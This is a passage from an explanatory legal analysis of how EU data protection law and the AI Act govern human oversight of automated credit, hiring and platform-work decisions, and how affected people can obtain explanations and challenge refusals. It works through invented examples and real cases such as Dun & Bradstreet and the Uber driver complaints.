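The exemption in the third row could matter more than the delay. According to the recitals, it covers every unit of a type and model if at least one unit was lawfully on the market before the deadline. A provider that sells its scoring software to a single bank in November 2027 could apparently keep selling the same design for years, and a bank that bought it in 2029 would not have to comply with Article 26. Lenders retrain their models from time to time, so how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on whether retraining counts as a significant change in design.

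The same law weakened an existing training duty. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently. Now they must take measures to help staff develop that understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level. Until December 2027, the GDPR is Marta's main protection against a badly prepared reviewer.

### What should the overseer want?

An interdisciplinary account of oversight by Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, deals with motives directly. The seven researchers take reducing risk to be the main objective of oversight, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions are met:

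- *Causal power* means being able to change the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives the overseer only a "pseudo-option".
- *Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation, including which action would avert the risk.
- *Self-control* means being able to choose an action and carry it through. An overseer may lose it through exhaustion, or because the job is so dull that no normal person could concentrate.
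- *Fitting intentions* means wanting to reduce risks while taking suitable account of other factors, such as the interests of users and other stakeholders.

In their view, the first three conditions together make the overseer morally responsible, but a responsible overseer can still be useless or harmful. Their example is a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides its output whenever it ranks people of colour highly. More training or a better screen would only help this overseer discriminate.

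Most conflicts are less obvious. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who must invite only the best candidates to interview and also reduce unfairness in the software's selection. If the only way to reduce unfairness is to invite people who look less suitable, the manager must neglect one of these duties. Priya is in this position, and so is Jonas if he has to protect both the bank's margins and the applicants. Either of them can fail the fourth condition without having bad motives.

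A weakness of the definition is that the overseer's intentions must fit their role, which the employer describes. If the bank describes Jonas's role as preventing losses, then wanting to prevent losses fits it. Sterz and colleagues avoid this problem by tying the role to reducing risk, but "suitable account" leaves open how much an applicant's interests should count against the bank's. The EDPS is more specific and includes affected people among those whose interests the overseer must consider, "both individually and collectively". It also warns that a reviewer may agree with an unfair result from the software, such as excessive loan costs or wages set to favour profits over workers.

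The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) gives the example of Robodebt, the Australian scheme that matched tax data with welfare recipients' reported income and sent out debt notices. Staff could in theory override a notice, but their targets rewarded the number of notices over accuracy. The EDPS treats this as a failure of intentions. Management set those targets, so replacing the staff with kinder people would probably have achieved little.

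Sterz and colleagues compared their conditions with the AI Act and found the first three reflected in Articles 14 and 26. They found little direct equivalent of fitting intentions, because the law regulates actions and not motives. They suggest that the Act's heavy penalties encourage people to comply. But the bank avoids a penalty by meeting its duties, and none of those duties covers whose side Jonas should take in a close case. They also noticed that Article 14 requires overseers to be able to interpret the system's output but doesn't mention its input. Marta's problem is in the input, which left out her new contract.

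*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, a 2025 study based on design workshops, accepts that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly, but suggests that motivating and satisfying work could make overseers more likely to have suitable intentions. Such work may help with a bored reviewer, but it does less about a conflict of interest. Jonas's job is to prevent losses, so more motivation will lead him to prevent more of them.

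A regulator could measure whom Jonas's work benefits, even though nobody can inspect his motives. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. In an experiment, the regulator could plant 20 mistaken approvals and 20 mistaken refusals among Jonas's files. If he finds 18 of the approvals and only 7 of the refusals, his review protects the bank much better than it protects applicants. This would not prove that he favours the bank, as bankers interviewed for the Joint Research Centre's study said they did, because the refusals may have been harder to spot. But the bank would have to correct the imbalance whatever its cause.

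### Who speaks for affected people before a system is used?

Affected people could have more influence before the bank buys the software or sets Jonas's targets. One opportunity is the data protection impact assessment under Article 35 of the GDPR, in which the bank must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to data subjects and set out measures to address those risks. The measures must take account of data subjects and "other persons concerned", which could include Marta's partner.

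Under Article 35(9), the bank must also seek the views of data subjects or their representatives, but only "where appropriate" and without prejudice to commercial or public interests or the security of the processing. The bank makes the initial decision about whether consultation is appropriate. Levitina warns that controllers may use these grounds to leave people out, and that consultation can become a formality if the people consulted lack the time or knowledge to engage with it.

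The bank's choice of whom to ask also matters. Its existing borrowers are easy to reach, but they are the people its software accepted. The applicants it refused have no account with the bank and little reason to answer a survey. A debt advice charity would probably know more about them than a customer panel does. Levitina similarly proposes that a designated representative, such as a non-profit organisation, act for data subjects much as a consumer group acts for consumers. Such organisations already exist, but their resources are limited.

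The AI Act adds a fundamental rights impact assessment. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance must carry one out before first using a high-risk system. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. A public job centre would need an assessment, and so would Marta's bank if it runs the scoring system itself. If the bank only buys a finished score, it may argue that the scoring company is the deployer. Although its software rejects thousands of people, Priya's employer needs no assessment unless it provides public services.

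The assessment must name the people and groups likely to be affected, the specific risks of harm to them, the arrangements for human oversight and what the deployer will do if a risk materialises, including how it will handle complaints. This is broader than the GDPR's focus on data subjects. The deployer must report the results to the market surveillance authority, but Article 27 does not require it to consult the affected groups. Recital 96 says only that deployers could involve representatives of those groups where appropriate.

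Naming groups one at a time can also hide unequal treatment of people who belong to more than one. Software could refuse women as often as men, and migrants as often as non-migrants, yet refuse migrant women far more often than migrant men. *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (Lasek-Markey and Hogan, 2025) examines whether these assessments are adequate, taking such overlapping disadvantages into account.

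The 2026 amending law lets deployers meet part of their duty by copying or cross-referring to the GDPR assessment. This saves duplicate work, but a bank that copies a document about data subjects into one about affected groups could easily leave out anyone affected who is not a data subject. The AI Office, the Commission department that will provide a questionnaire for these assessments, could prevent this by including separate questions about these people. CADE's *ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights publish guide* describes the two human rights organisations' guide, which aims to make the assessment more than a formality. According to *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, Article 27 sets only a minimum for public-sector deployers, so member states could require stricter scrutiny before a public body uses a system.

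#### Works councils

Employees often have better-organised representatives than borrowers do. Germany's Works Constitution Act gives the works council, which a company's employees elect, a say in introducing technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. The council must also approve guidelines for choosing whom to recruit, transfer or dismiss, even if the employer uses AI to draw them up. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. The law also treats an outside expert as necessary when the council has to assess AI.

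This is a much stronger position than the AI Act's duty to inform workers, and it comes close to the "seat at the table" that the EDPS recommends for workers' representatives and affected communities. (The EU's Platform Work Directive has separate rules for people such as Uber's drivers.) But the 9,500 applicants whose applications Priya never reads didn't elect her company's works council. The council may well want fair recruitment, but it also has reason to favour colleagues applying for the same jobs.

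#### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU and has more members. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence requires states to manage the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Under Article 16, states must do this in a way that considers the perspectives of people whose rights may be affected, again "where appropriate". These people need not be data subjects, so the article could cover Marta's partner.

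The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU had ratified the convention on 15 May 2026, and the convention had 21 signatories by mid-June. It takes effect about three months after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, according to the encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* gives no effective date for the EU.

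Even then, the convention will bind states, not Marta's bank. States must address the risks from private companies but may choose how. Ukraine, for example, has declared that it will take "other appropriate measures" for private entities, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. The convention could support a campaign for stronger national rules, but it is unlikely to help anyone overturn a particular refusal.

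### People whom data protection reaches poorly

Marta's partner loses the home improvements the loan would have paid for, but he is a data subject only if the bank processed data about him. If she entered his salary on the form, he can check that the figure is right. He might also argue that the refusal "similarly significantly affects" him under Article 22. The bank would reply that he was not *subject* to a decision, because only Marta applied. The bank's reading is more natural, even though the refusal may affect them both equally.

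People who share an inferred trait have a different problem. Each of them is a data subject, but their rights don't address what went wrong. Suppose the bank's software finds that people who shop online at night repay 88% of the time. The bank's minimum is 90%, so it refuses all 5,000 night-time shoppers who apply, including the 4,400 who would have repaid. Every file and the statistic itself may be accurate, so Jonas would find nothing to correct. The applicants may never learn that they belong to the group.

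The statistic identifies nobody, so the GDPR doesn't cover it until the bank applies it to a person. An applicant could not have prevented this by keeping her data out of the software's training either, because the bank can learn the pattern from everyone else. Equality law may help if the trait stands in for something like ethnicity, but it does not protect people simply for shopping at night.

A decision about one person can harm another. The applicant ranked 501st on Priya's list may have missed the top 500 because the software misread a rival's diploma. His own data are correct, so asking to see them won't reveal the mistake. Levitina notes that people can hardly judge whether a decision was fair and consistent without seeing comparable decisions about others.

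If a police system underestimates the danger from a violent man, his partner bears the consequences. An overseer who served only the interests of the man, who is the data subject, would put her at further risk. This is a good reason not to define the overseer's job as taking the data subject's side. The AI Act's broader aim of reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights suits such cases better because it covers both people.

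Collective rights could fill some of these gaps. A group's representative might have a right to comment before the bank uses a system, to see refusal rates for different groups or to demand an answer about a suspicious pattern. A representative who could compare many files might find patterns that Jonas would miss. Acting together would also make small losses worth pursuing. If faulty software adds €30 to the cost of each of 5,000 loans, few borrowers will spend a day complaining, even though they have lost €150,000 between them.

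Deciding who may speak for the group is difficult. Employees can vote out a works council, but night-time shoppers have never met, and an organisation that claims to represent them has largely appointed itself. The shoppers may also want different things. The 4,400 who would repay could gain if the bank collected more data to tell them apart from the other 600. Those 600 would lose their chance of a loan, and some of the 4,400 might prefer to keep their privacy. Some members would therefore object to anything the representative agreed to.

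This is a serious objection to letting a representative consent on other people's behalf. It is much weaker against a right to inspect results and ask questions, because members give up nothing when an organisation learns that the bank refuses one group twice as often as another. The bank may need sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to calculate those rates. Since July 2026, Article 4a of the AI Act has allowed deployers to process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases, under strict safeguards. But the article does not require deployers to look for bias, and it does not give the groups concerned a right to demand that they do.

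## What can an affected person find out?

Marta can use the GDPR to ask about her own case. She learned nothing from the refusal email about what Jonas did with her file. Until she knows more, she can't tell whether she has a right to contest the refusal or what she would argue.

### The duty to explain and its limits

Three articles of the GDPR deal with what people can find out. Article 13 lists what the bank must tell Marta when it collects data from her, as it does through the application form. Article 14 covers organisations, such as the scoring company, that got her data from elsewhere. Article 15 lets her ask the bank or the scoring company for information later.

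Articles 13, 14 and 15 of the GDPR contain the same clause on automated decisions. The controller must tell the person about any automated decision-making "referred to in Article 22(1) and (4)". "At least in those cases", it must also give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and likely consequences of the processing for the person.

The reference to Article 22 ties these duties to solely automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a refused phone contract, the CJEU held that the main purpose of the information is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision. Those are rights under Article 22(3), so if Jonas really did decide, Marta has neither and, on this reasoning, less need of an explanation.

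But she is entitled to the explanation only if his review was nominal, and she may need the explanation to show that it was.

The words "at least in those cases" set a minimum, so a bank may explain more. Under Recital 60, people should also be told more broadly about profiling and its consequences, although a recital creates no duty by itself. In the Uber and Ola cases, the Amsterdam court required no more than the minimum.

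If the bank replies that Jonas decided, Marta still has her other rights under Article 15. She can get a copy of her personal data and learn why the bank uses the data, who received them, how long the bank will keep them, and where it got any data she didn't supply. The CJEU includes a credit profile in what a person can obtain this way. Marta could therefore see her score, notice that the bank's records show a temporary contract, and find out which company supplied the score.

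She should also ask for any notes Jonas made about her and for the times at which he opened and closed the file. The bank may resist, but learning that Jonas opened the file two seconds before confirming the refusal would help her judge how carefully he reviewed it. An ordinary access request does not oblige the bank to explain how her data led to the score, or how the score led to the refusal.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

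In the Dun & Bradstreet case, a woman identified in the judgment as CK applied for a mobile phone contract that cost €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, had found her insufficiently creditworthy. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic behind the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that anything it had not already disclosed was a trade secret.

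In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed Article 15. The agency had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which was not enough for her to understand how it had arrived at her score. The ruling was final, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the agency had done enough, even though the agency had given CK no further information since the ruling.

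CK went to court again, this time against the city. By then there was another reason to doubt what the agency had told her. Her credit standing was very good according to the agency's information, but the profiling behind the refusal had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month.

The Vienna court appointed an expert, who drew up a list of what the agency would have to disclose:

- the personal data it had used to build each factor in the score
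- the mathematical formula
- the value it had given CK for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted the agency to give CK a list of the scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this. This answer would have been very thorough, but it involved other people's data, and few phone customers could have made much use of it.

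The CJEU, by contrast, held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of the result it produced for them. The controller must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data in a form that is concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible.

The Court compared translations of the GDPR to work out what "meaningful" requires. The Dutch and Portuguese versions use words for "useful", the Romanian version uses a word for "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish versions stress importance. The English and German words can mean both that the information is easy to understand and that it has some value. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so true and important information does not meet the requirement if it is incomprehensible.

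This is why it isn't enough to hand over a formula or a detailed description of every step, since neither is concise and intelligible. But however complex its system, a controller must describe the process well enough for the person to understand which of their data it used. For a credit score, the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far the result would have changed with different data.

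The word "actually" matters for CK. If the agency had not sent her the profile that the phone operator relied on, she could obtain it through an ordinary access request. The agency would also have to explain how it arrived at that profile and why the result differed from the one it had given her.

The Vienna court had worried that a controller could supply false information if people could not check it. The CJEU only partly dealt with this. People can verify their own data through an ordinary access request, but the Court did not require the agency to give CK everything on the expert's list. A short, readable explanation is also easier to make up than a formula that has to produce the right number. Someone who suspects that an explanation is false will probably need an authority or a court to examine the system.

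### Two answers Marta might get

Suppose Marta asks how the software arrived at her refusal, and that the decision counts as solely automated. This invented answer would not meet the CJEU's standard:

> We calculated your score using a recognised statistical method that gives appropriate weight to a range of personal and financial factors. Unfortunately, your score did not meet the requirements for this product.

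The company could send the same two sentences to every applicant it refuses. The sentences don't identify any of Marta's data and give her nothing to dispute. A formula with forty coefficients would contain far more information, but she would have to work out the answer herself.

The following answer, which the bank might write with the scoring company's help, probably would be enough:

> We used your income, your type of employment contract, how long you have lived at your address and your payment record. Your score was 61 out of 100, and our software refuses applications below 65. Our records show a temporary contract. With a permanent one and no other changes, your score would have been 68. An unpaid phone bill of €180 from March also lowered your score. Without it, the score would have been 63.

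Marta can see that the contract entry is out of date and that the contract she signed last week would have got her past the threshold. She can also check whether she owes the €180, although clearing up that entry alone would not have been enough. An explanation like this is more useful to her than to Jonas because she knows what is missing from the software's data.

Such an explanation can still mislead her, since the company chooses which changes to report. The company might tell her that she would have scored 66 if she had been ten years older, which may be true but doesn't help her much. It might also leave out that her postcode lowered her score by four points. The CJEU's standard should rule out hiding the postcode, because she has to be able to understand which data the company used. It is less clear that the standard requires a company to pick the most useful comparison.

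### Who decides what is secret?

Austrian law denied people access, as a rule, if disclosure would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow a member state to fix the result in advance like this, because the interests have to be weighed in each case. A controller that considers information protected must hand it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, such as the scores on the expert's list.

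The controller takes a fairly small risk by disclosing the information to the authority, since the authority's staff have a duty of professional secrecy. But the person may have to accept someone else's judgment about information she never sees. The Court also repeated that the result should not be a refusal to provide any information at all.

Much of what Marta needs to know would be of little use to a competitor, such as the fact that a permanent contract would have added seven points to one applicant's score. But if 5,000 applicants pooled their answers, someone might reconstruct much of the model, and future applicants could learn which claims are worth exaggerating. The scoring company has a real interest in preventing that, but this interest is a weak reason for telling Marta nothing about her own refusal.

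The procedure can also be slow. The CJEU answered the Vienna court's questions in February 2025, more than five years after CK won her final ruling.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives affected people a separate right to an explanation. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, on the European Commission's website, has the current text. The table compares this right with the one in Article 15 of the GDPR.

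| | Article 15 GDPR | Article 86 AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the decision | Automated processing alone | Output from a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure |
| Effect on the person | Legal or similarly significant | Legal or similarly significant, and in the person's view harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Who must answer | The controller | The deployer |
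| What they must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision |

Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, which could help Marta a great deal. A bank that points to Jonas's review may avoid the GDPR's duty to explain, but it would still have to explain its decision under the AI Act, so it would gain less from a nominal review. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so the two explanations should rarely overlap. EU or national law may also make exceptions to this right.

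The deployer's answer could still reveal little. The bank might write that its software recommended a refusal and that an employee then decided, without saying whether the employee opened the file. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. On that reading, the bank would also have to say what Jonas considered besides the score. If it bought the system from another company, it would need to know enough about the score to explain how it contributed to the refusal.

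It is unclear whether Marta can use Article 86 yet. Under the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the AI Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the exceptions. But the rules that classify lending and hiring systems as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027. A bank could argue that it has no "high-risk" system before then and so doesn't have to explain its decision.

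Marta could answer that Annex III already lists credit scoring. She could add that the amending law, as published on EUR-Lex, justifies the delay only for obligations in Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that provisions the amendment did not postpone keep their original dates. Both arguments are plausible, so she would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone until a court or the legislature settles the question.

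### What people have obtained so far

Authorities have already fined companies for breaching the GDPR's duty to explain. In the Hamburg case of 2025, a financial company's software had refused several customers' credit card applications despite their good credit ratings, and the company did not give them adequate information when they asked why. According to the HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), the authority fined the company €492,000, after reducing the amount considerably because the company had cooperated and worked to improve its process. In an earlier case, reported in IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision-making*, the Berlin authority fined a bank €300,000 for failing to explain an automated refusal of a credit card.

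Both cases involved automated decisions, so neither company could point to someone like Jonas, and both clearly had a duty to explain. The Hamburg customers, like CK, also had good credit ratings, which gave them an obvious reason to question a refusal. Applicants with middling ratings may assume that the software was right and never ask.

Drivers have used access requests on a larger scale. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes how six Uber drivers asked for their personal data and for information about how the company's systems handled matching, pricing and ratings. There was a similar case against Ola. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered both companies to disclose specified personal data and meaningful information about certain automated systems. Uber did not promptly carry out the ruling and later incurred penalties.

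Workers who coordinate their requests for records can learn things that one person can't. Suppose a driver discovers that a reviewer confirmed his suspension eight seconds after the software proposed it. The company can reply that his was an unusually clear case. If 50 drivers obtain the same kind of record and 45 of them find a gap of less than ten seconds, that reply becomes very hard to believe. Such evidence could show outsiders that a review was nominal, but only if companies have to answer each request.

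### When is a request abusive?

Companies may soon have more grounds for refusing requests. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, the package that included the amendment postponing the AI Act's duties, also has a part on data protection, which is still under negotiation. At present, the GDPR lets a controller charge for a request or refuse it if the controller can prove that it is manifestly unfounded or excessive. The Commission would extend this to requests from a person who "exploits the rights conferred by the GDPR for purposes other than data protection", as quoted by the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation.

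There is a sensible case for some limit on access requests. Suppose an employee leaves a company after ten years, demands every email that mentions him and offers to withdraw the request for €5,000. If there are 40,000 emails and checking each for other people's data takes 30 seconds, the work takes 333 hours. The company may well find it cheaper to pay him, whether or not his complaint has merit. People can also use access requests to get around court rules on what each side must disclose.

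In its published case, the Commission presents the package more generally as a way to simplify the rules and make companies more competitive. It estimates that the package will save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That estimate covers the whole package, so it doesn't show how much the limit on access would save.

The EU's data protection regulators accept part of the idea. In their joint opinion, they welcome a clearer definition of abuse but would link it to abusive intention, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. In the example, the employee's request would probably count as abusive under the regulators' test, because he wants to be paid for withdrawing it. A driver who wants to know why Uber blocked him, and plans to use the answer in an employment dispute, has no abusive intention. Under the Commission's wording, he might still lose access, because his purpose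 goes beyond data protection.

Many people also request access for more than one purpose. Marta may want to correct the entry about her contract and also find out whether the software marked her down for her nationality, and she needs the same file for both. In the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, the CJEU listed court action and compensation under the GDPR among the rights that access supports, so collecting evidence for a GDPR claim should remain a legitimate purpose. Collecting evidence for a claim under employment or equality law would be less certain to qualify. Verfassungsblog (2025) adds that a controller cannot know what someone intends. An applicant who is candid about her other purposes might give the bank a reason to refuse, which a well-advised applicant would avoid by writing only that she wants to check her data.

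In a study that Turki reported in November 2026, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas Le Bonniec of the European Trade Union Institute considered how four workplace cases might have turned out under the proposed rules. All four, including the Uber and Ola cases, had led to enforcement or successful claims. The researchers concluded that employers would have broader grounds for resisting requests, and that workers might have to make narrower requests, dispute refusals or find a lawyer just to see what the employer already holds.

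This method can show which arguments employers would gain, but not how often courts would accept them, and a trade union institute has an interest in the answer. Still, the Commission proposed the changes without a full impact assessment, so it has no comparable study of its own. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung also recommends rejecting the limit, because workers rely on access to gather evidence for labour and data protection claims.

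The proposal is not yet law. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027 and notes that any line of the text could change before the two sides agree.

A limit on requests that are made with abusive intent, or that take too much work, would deal with the 40,000 emails without affecting most people who want to know how a company made a decision about them. Marta's request is small by comparison, because her score, the data behind it and the time Jonas spent on her file would fit on one page.

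## How can an affected person challenge the decision?

Suppose Marta learns that the bank's records still show her old temporary contract. She asks the bank to look at her application again. The bank replies that Jonas has already reviewed the refusal and that it audits its software every quarter.

Jonas's review and the audits don't answer Marta's request, because they are oversight the bank runs for itself. The bank decides when to check, which files to check and what counts as a mistake, and Marta takes no part. A review she can demand starts when she asks for it, concerns her own case and lets her add evidence the bank doesn't have.

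Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act deal only with the organisation's own oversight, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR covers both.

### Asking for a review

Suppose for now that Jonas had no part in the refusal, and that the bank let its software decide alone under the exception for contracts. Marta could then use all three rights in Article 22(3) in one short letter:

> Please have a member of staff reconsider my application. I now have a permanent contract, and I attach a copy. I therefore ask you to withdraw your refusal.

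An affected person is entitled to human intervention, so someone has to consider their case. According to Levitina, the Working Party's standards for real involvement also apply to a review on request, so it would not be enough for a reviewer to confirm the decision without considering the case.

The right to express her point of view lets Marta present facts that the software never had. That right would be of little use if the reviewer could only re-enter the data from her original form, so the bank must give the reviewer a way to take her new contract into account.

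The right to contest the decision lets her dispute the outcome even if every entry is correct. She might argue that one late phone payment shouldn't outweigh ten years of paying on time. None of these rights entitles her to the loan, and a reviewer may still refuse it after considering everything she sent.

Levitina notes that Article 22(3) doesn't expressly require a *person* to consider Marta's point of view or her challenge. In theory, the bank could feed her letter into another program. Levitina argues that another automated system can't logically make the final decision on a challenge to an automated decision.

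Companies that rely on the contract exception must still provide these safeguards. In June 2021, Italy's data protection authority fined the food delivery platform Foodinho €2.6 million over the algorithms it used to manage its riders. Lazcoz and de Hert report that one violation was relying on this exception without taking the measures that Article 22(3) requires. The fine also covered other violations, including discrimination, so it doesn't show how much Foodinho would have been fined for the missing safeguards alone.

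### What Article 22(3) leaves open

Article 22 of the GDPR sets no deadline for the review, but Article 12 requires the bank to tell Marta within one month what action it has taken on her request. The bank can extend this deadline by two months if the request is complex. It might also argue that a letter saying that a review has started is enough to meet the deadline.

The reviewer can be almost anyone at the bank. Article 22(3) refers to human intervention "on the part of the controller", so Marta can't insist on an outsider. Nothing expressly stops the bank from choosing the manager who set the software's threshold, even though that manager would be judging a complaint about their own work.

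The bank must give reasons if it takes no action. If it reviews the refusal and upholds it, Article 22(3) doesn't expressly require reasons. Recital 71, which isn't binding, says people should be able to obtain an explanation of the decision reached.

The original decision stays in force during the review. This matters little when a bank has refused someone an €8,000 loan, since the bank can't reasonably lend the money while it reconsiders. It matters far more to a driver who earns €600 a week through an app and loses €2,400 because the company takes four weeks to reverse a mistaken suspension.

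In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) model a fuller right to contest on due process, the American constitutional principle that the state must follow a fair procedure before it takes away someone's life, liberty or property. They classify ways of contesting a decision by whether the law sets detailed rules or an open standard, and by whether it provides only a procedure or also a substantive right.

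Article 22(3) is an open and mostly procedural standard. Marta may contest the refusal, but the article contains no test for when she should win. A deadline and a duty to give reasons would help, but a bank could meet both by sending everyone a prompt, well-written refusal. A substantive rule would help her more, such as one that overturns a refusal if an incorrect entry affected the outcome.

Detailed rules also have drawbacks. Two weeks may be too long for a driver with no income and too short for a complicated mortgage, and companies may do only what the rules list. Still, a person without a lawyer can tell much more easily whether a deadline has passed than whether a safeguard was "suitable".

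### How a poor review can leave Marta worse off

If Jonas did take part, Marta's right to a review depends on what he did before the refusal, and the result is rather perverse.

| Before the refusal | Can Marta demand a review under Article 22(3)? |
|---|---|
| The software decided alone, under the contract or consent exception | Yes |
| Jonas clicked "confirm" without reading the file | Yes, if the bank has one of those exceptions, but it will probably deny that the decision was solely automated |
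| Jonas read the file for ten minutes but overlooked her new contract | No |

Marta is therefore best placed to get a careful review if no human has been involved at all.

This is because the GDPR regulates the processing of personal data and was never meant to provide an appeal against every bad human judgment. A bank manager who refused a loan in 1980 after a short conversation didn't have to hear the customer again either. But Jonas differs from that manager because the software proposed the refusal, its data contained the mistake, and he merely failed to notice it. It would make more sense to give Marta a right to have the decision reviewed whenever software made *or supported* it.

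Under the SCHUFA judgment, the score is itself a solely automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it, whatever Jonas did afterwards. Marta could then ask the scoring company to have a person check the score. But a better score wouldn't oblige the bank to reopen her application, and the Austrian energy customer's better score came too late.

### The routes that remain

Suppose that Jonas's review was real and the bank refuses to look again. Marta still has several other ways to challenge what happened.

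If a bank refused an applicant because of outdated data, her simplest option is to have the data corrected. Under Article 16 of the GDPR, she can ask the bank to correct or complete its records, and her new contract is the only proof she needs. If a scoring company held the outdated entry, it must also tell the organisations that received the entry about the correction, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Correcting the entry doesn't undo the refusal, so her best move may be to apply again afterwards.

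She can also object under Article 21, probably to the scoring company's use of her data, because the company is more likely than the bank to rely on legitimate interests. She would have to explain her situation, for example that her score suffers because she moved house four times while caring for a sick parent. But even if the company stops using her data, she may gain little, because a lender may be as wary of an applicant with hardly any data as of one with a low score.

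A complaint to the data protection authority is free. Marta has to describe what happened and attach any evidence she has, but she doesn't need to prove how the bank handled her application, because the authority can demand its records. She must identify a breach of data protection law, such as the use of outdated data or a human review in name only, since the authority won't decide whether she deserved the loan.

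The main obstacle to a complaint is how long it takes. The French authority, CNIL, says it received the Uber drivers' complaint in 2020, and the Dutch authority began investigating in April 2021, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The complaint led to a €10 million fine in 2023 for informing drivers poorly and a €290 million fine in 2024 for data transfers. The fine for automated decisions came only in August 2026. The European Data Protection Board dates the incidents to 2018 to 2022, so some drivers had waited eight years since losing access to their accounts. Marta can go to court if the authority rejects her complaint or doesn't update her for three months.

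She can also sue the bank under Article 79, in the country where she lives, without waiting for the authority. She must show that the bank infringed her rights under the GDPR, although its duty to demonstrate compliance should help her if the bank has no records of the review. Cost is a serious obstacle, since ten hours of a lawyer's time at €200 an hour would come to a quarter of the loan. A court can order the bank to correct data or provide information, but the GDPR gives it no basis for ordering the bank to lend.

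#### Claiming damages

Article 82 entitles people to compensation for material and non-material damage caused by an infringement. In a 2023 case against the Austrian postal service, the CJEU held that claimants must show that the infringement caused them damage, but that the damage doesn't have to reach any minimum level of seriousness.

Suppose Marta borrows the €8,000 from another lender at 9% interest instead of 6%. Over four years, this costs her about €540 more. She can easily prove that amount, but not that the infringement caused the loss. If the infringement was that nobody properly reviewed her case, the bank can argue that a proper review would also have ended in a refusal. She would need evidence that it would not have, such as an explanation showing that a permanent contract would have taken her score above the threshold. She can also claim for distress, but she has to show that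 she suffered it.

If the infringement and the damage are established, the bank escapes liability only by proving that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage. She therefore doesn't have to prove that the bank was at fault, but she still has to prove that the infringement caused the damage.

#### Acting through an association

Few people will spend €2,000 to recover €540. Article 80 lets Marta authorise a non-profit organisation that works on data protection to complain or sue on her behalf. The organisation can claim damages for her only if national law allows it. Member states may also let such organisations challenge infringements without anyone's authorisation, but Article 80 does not let them claim damages this way. A 2020 EU directive lets approved organisations bring collective claims for consumers, including for breaches of the GDPR.

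The organisation still needs evidence of an infringement, but it can gather this from many people and share the cost between them. The main obstacle is that the organisation chooses its cases. A charity with two lawyers will probably be more interested in a fault that affected 1,000 borrowers than in Jonas's failure to notice one contract.

A person whose complaint succeeds may still have to claim compensation separately. The €825 million fine doesn't compensate any of the Uber drivers. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that helped the drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation. Uber says that only a few drivers were affected and that it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe in 2021 for low ratings. That may be a reason for a smaller fine, but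 it doesn't reduce any individual driver's loss.

### A more detailed model for platform workers

People who work through apps are due to get much more specific rights under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive. It regulates the software that companies use to hire, pay, supervise and dismiss them.

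Suppose a ride-hailing company's software suspects Karim, a driver, of fraud on 1 June. Under Article 10(5), a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate his account, and any other decision that harms him as much. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this rule has no exceptions for contracts, consent or national law. So the company could not defend an automatic block, even a temporary one, by arguing that the contract made it necessary.

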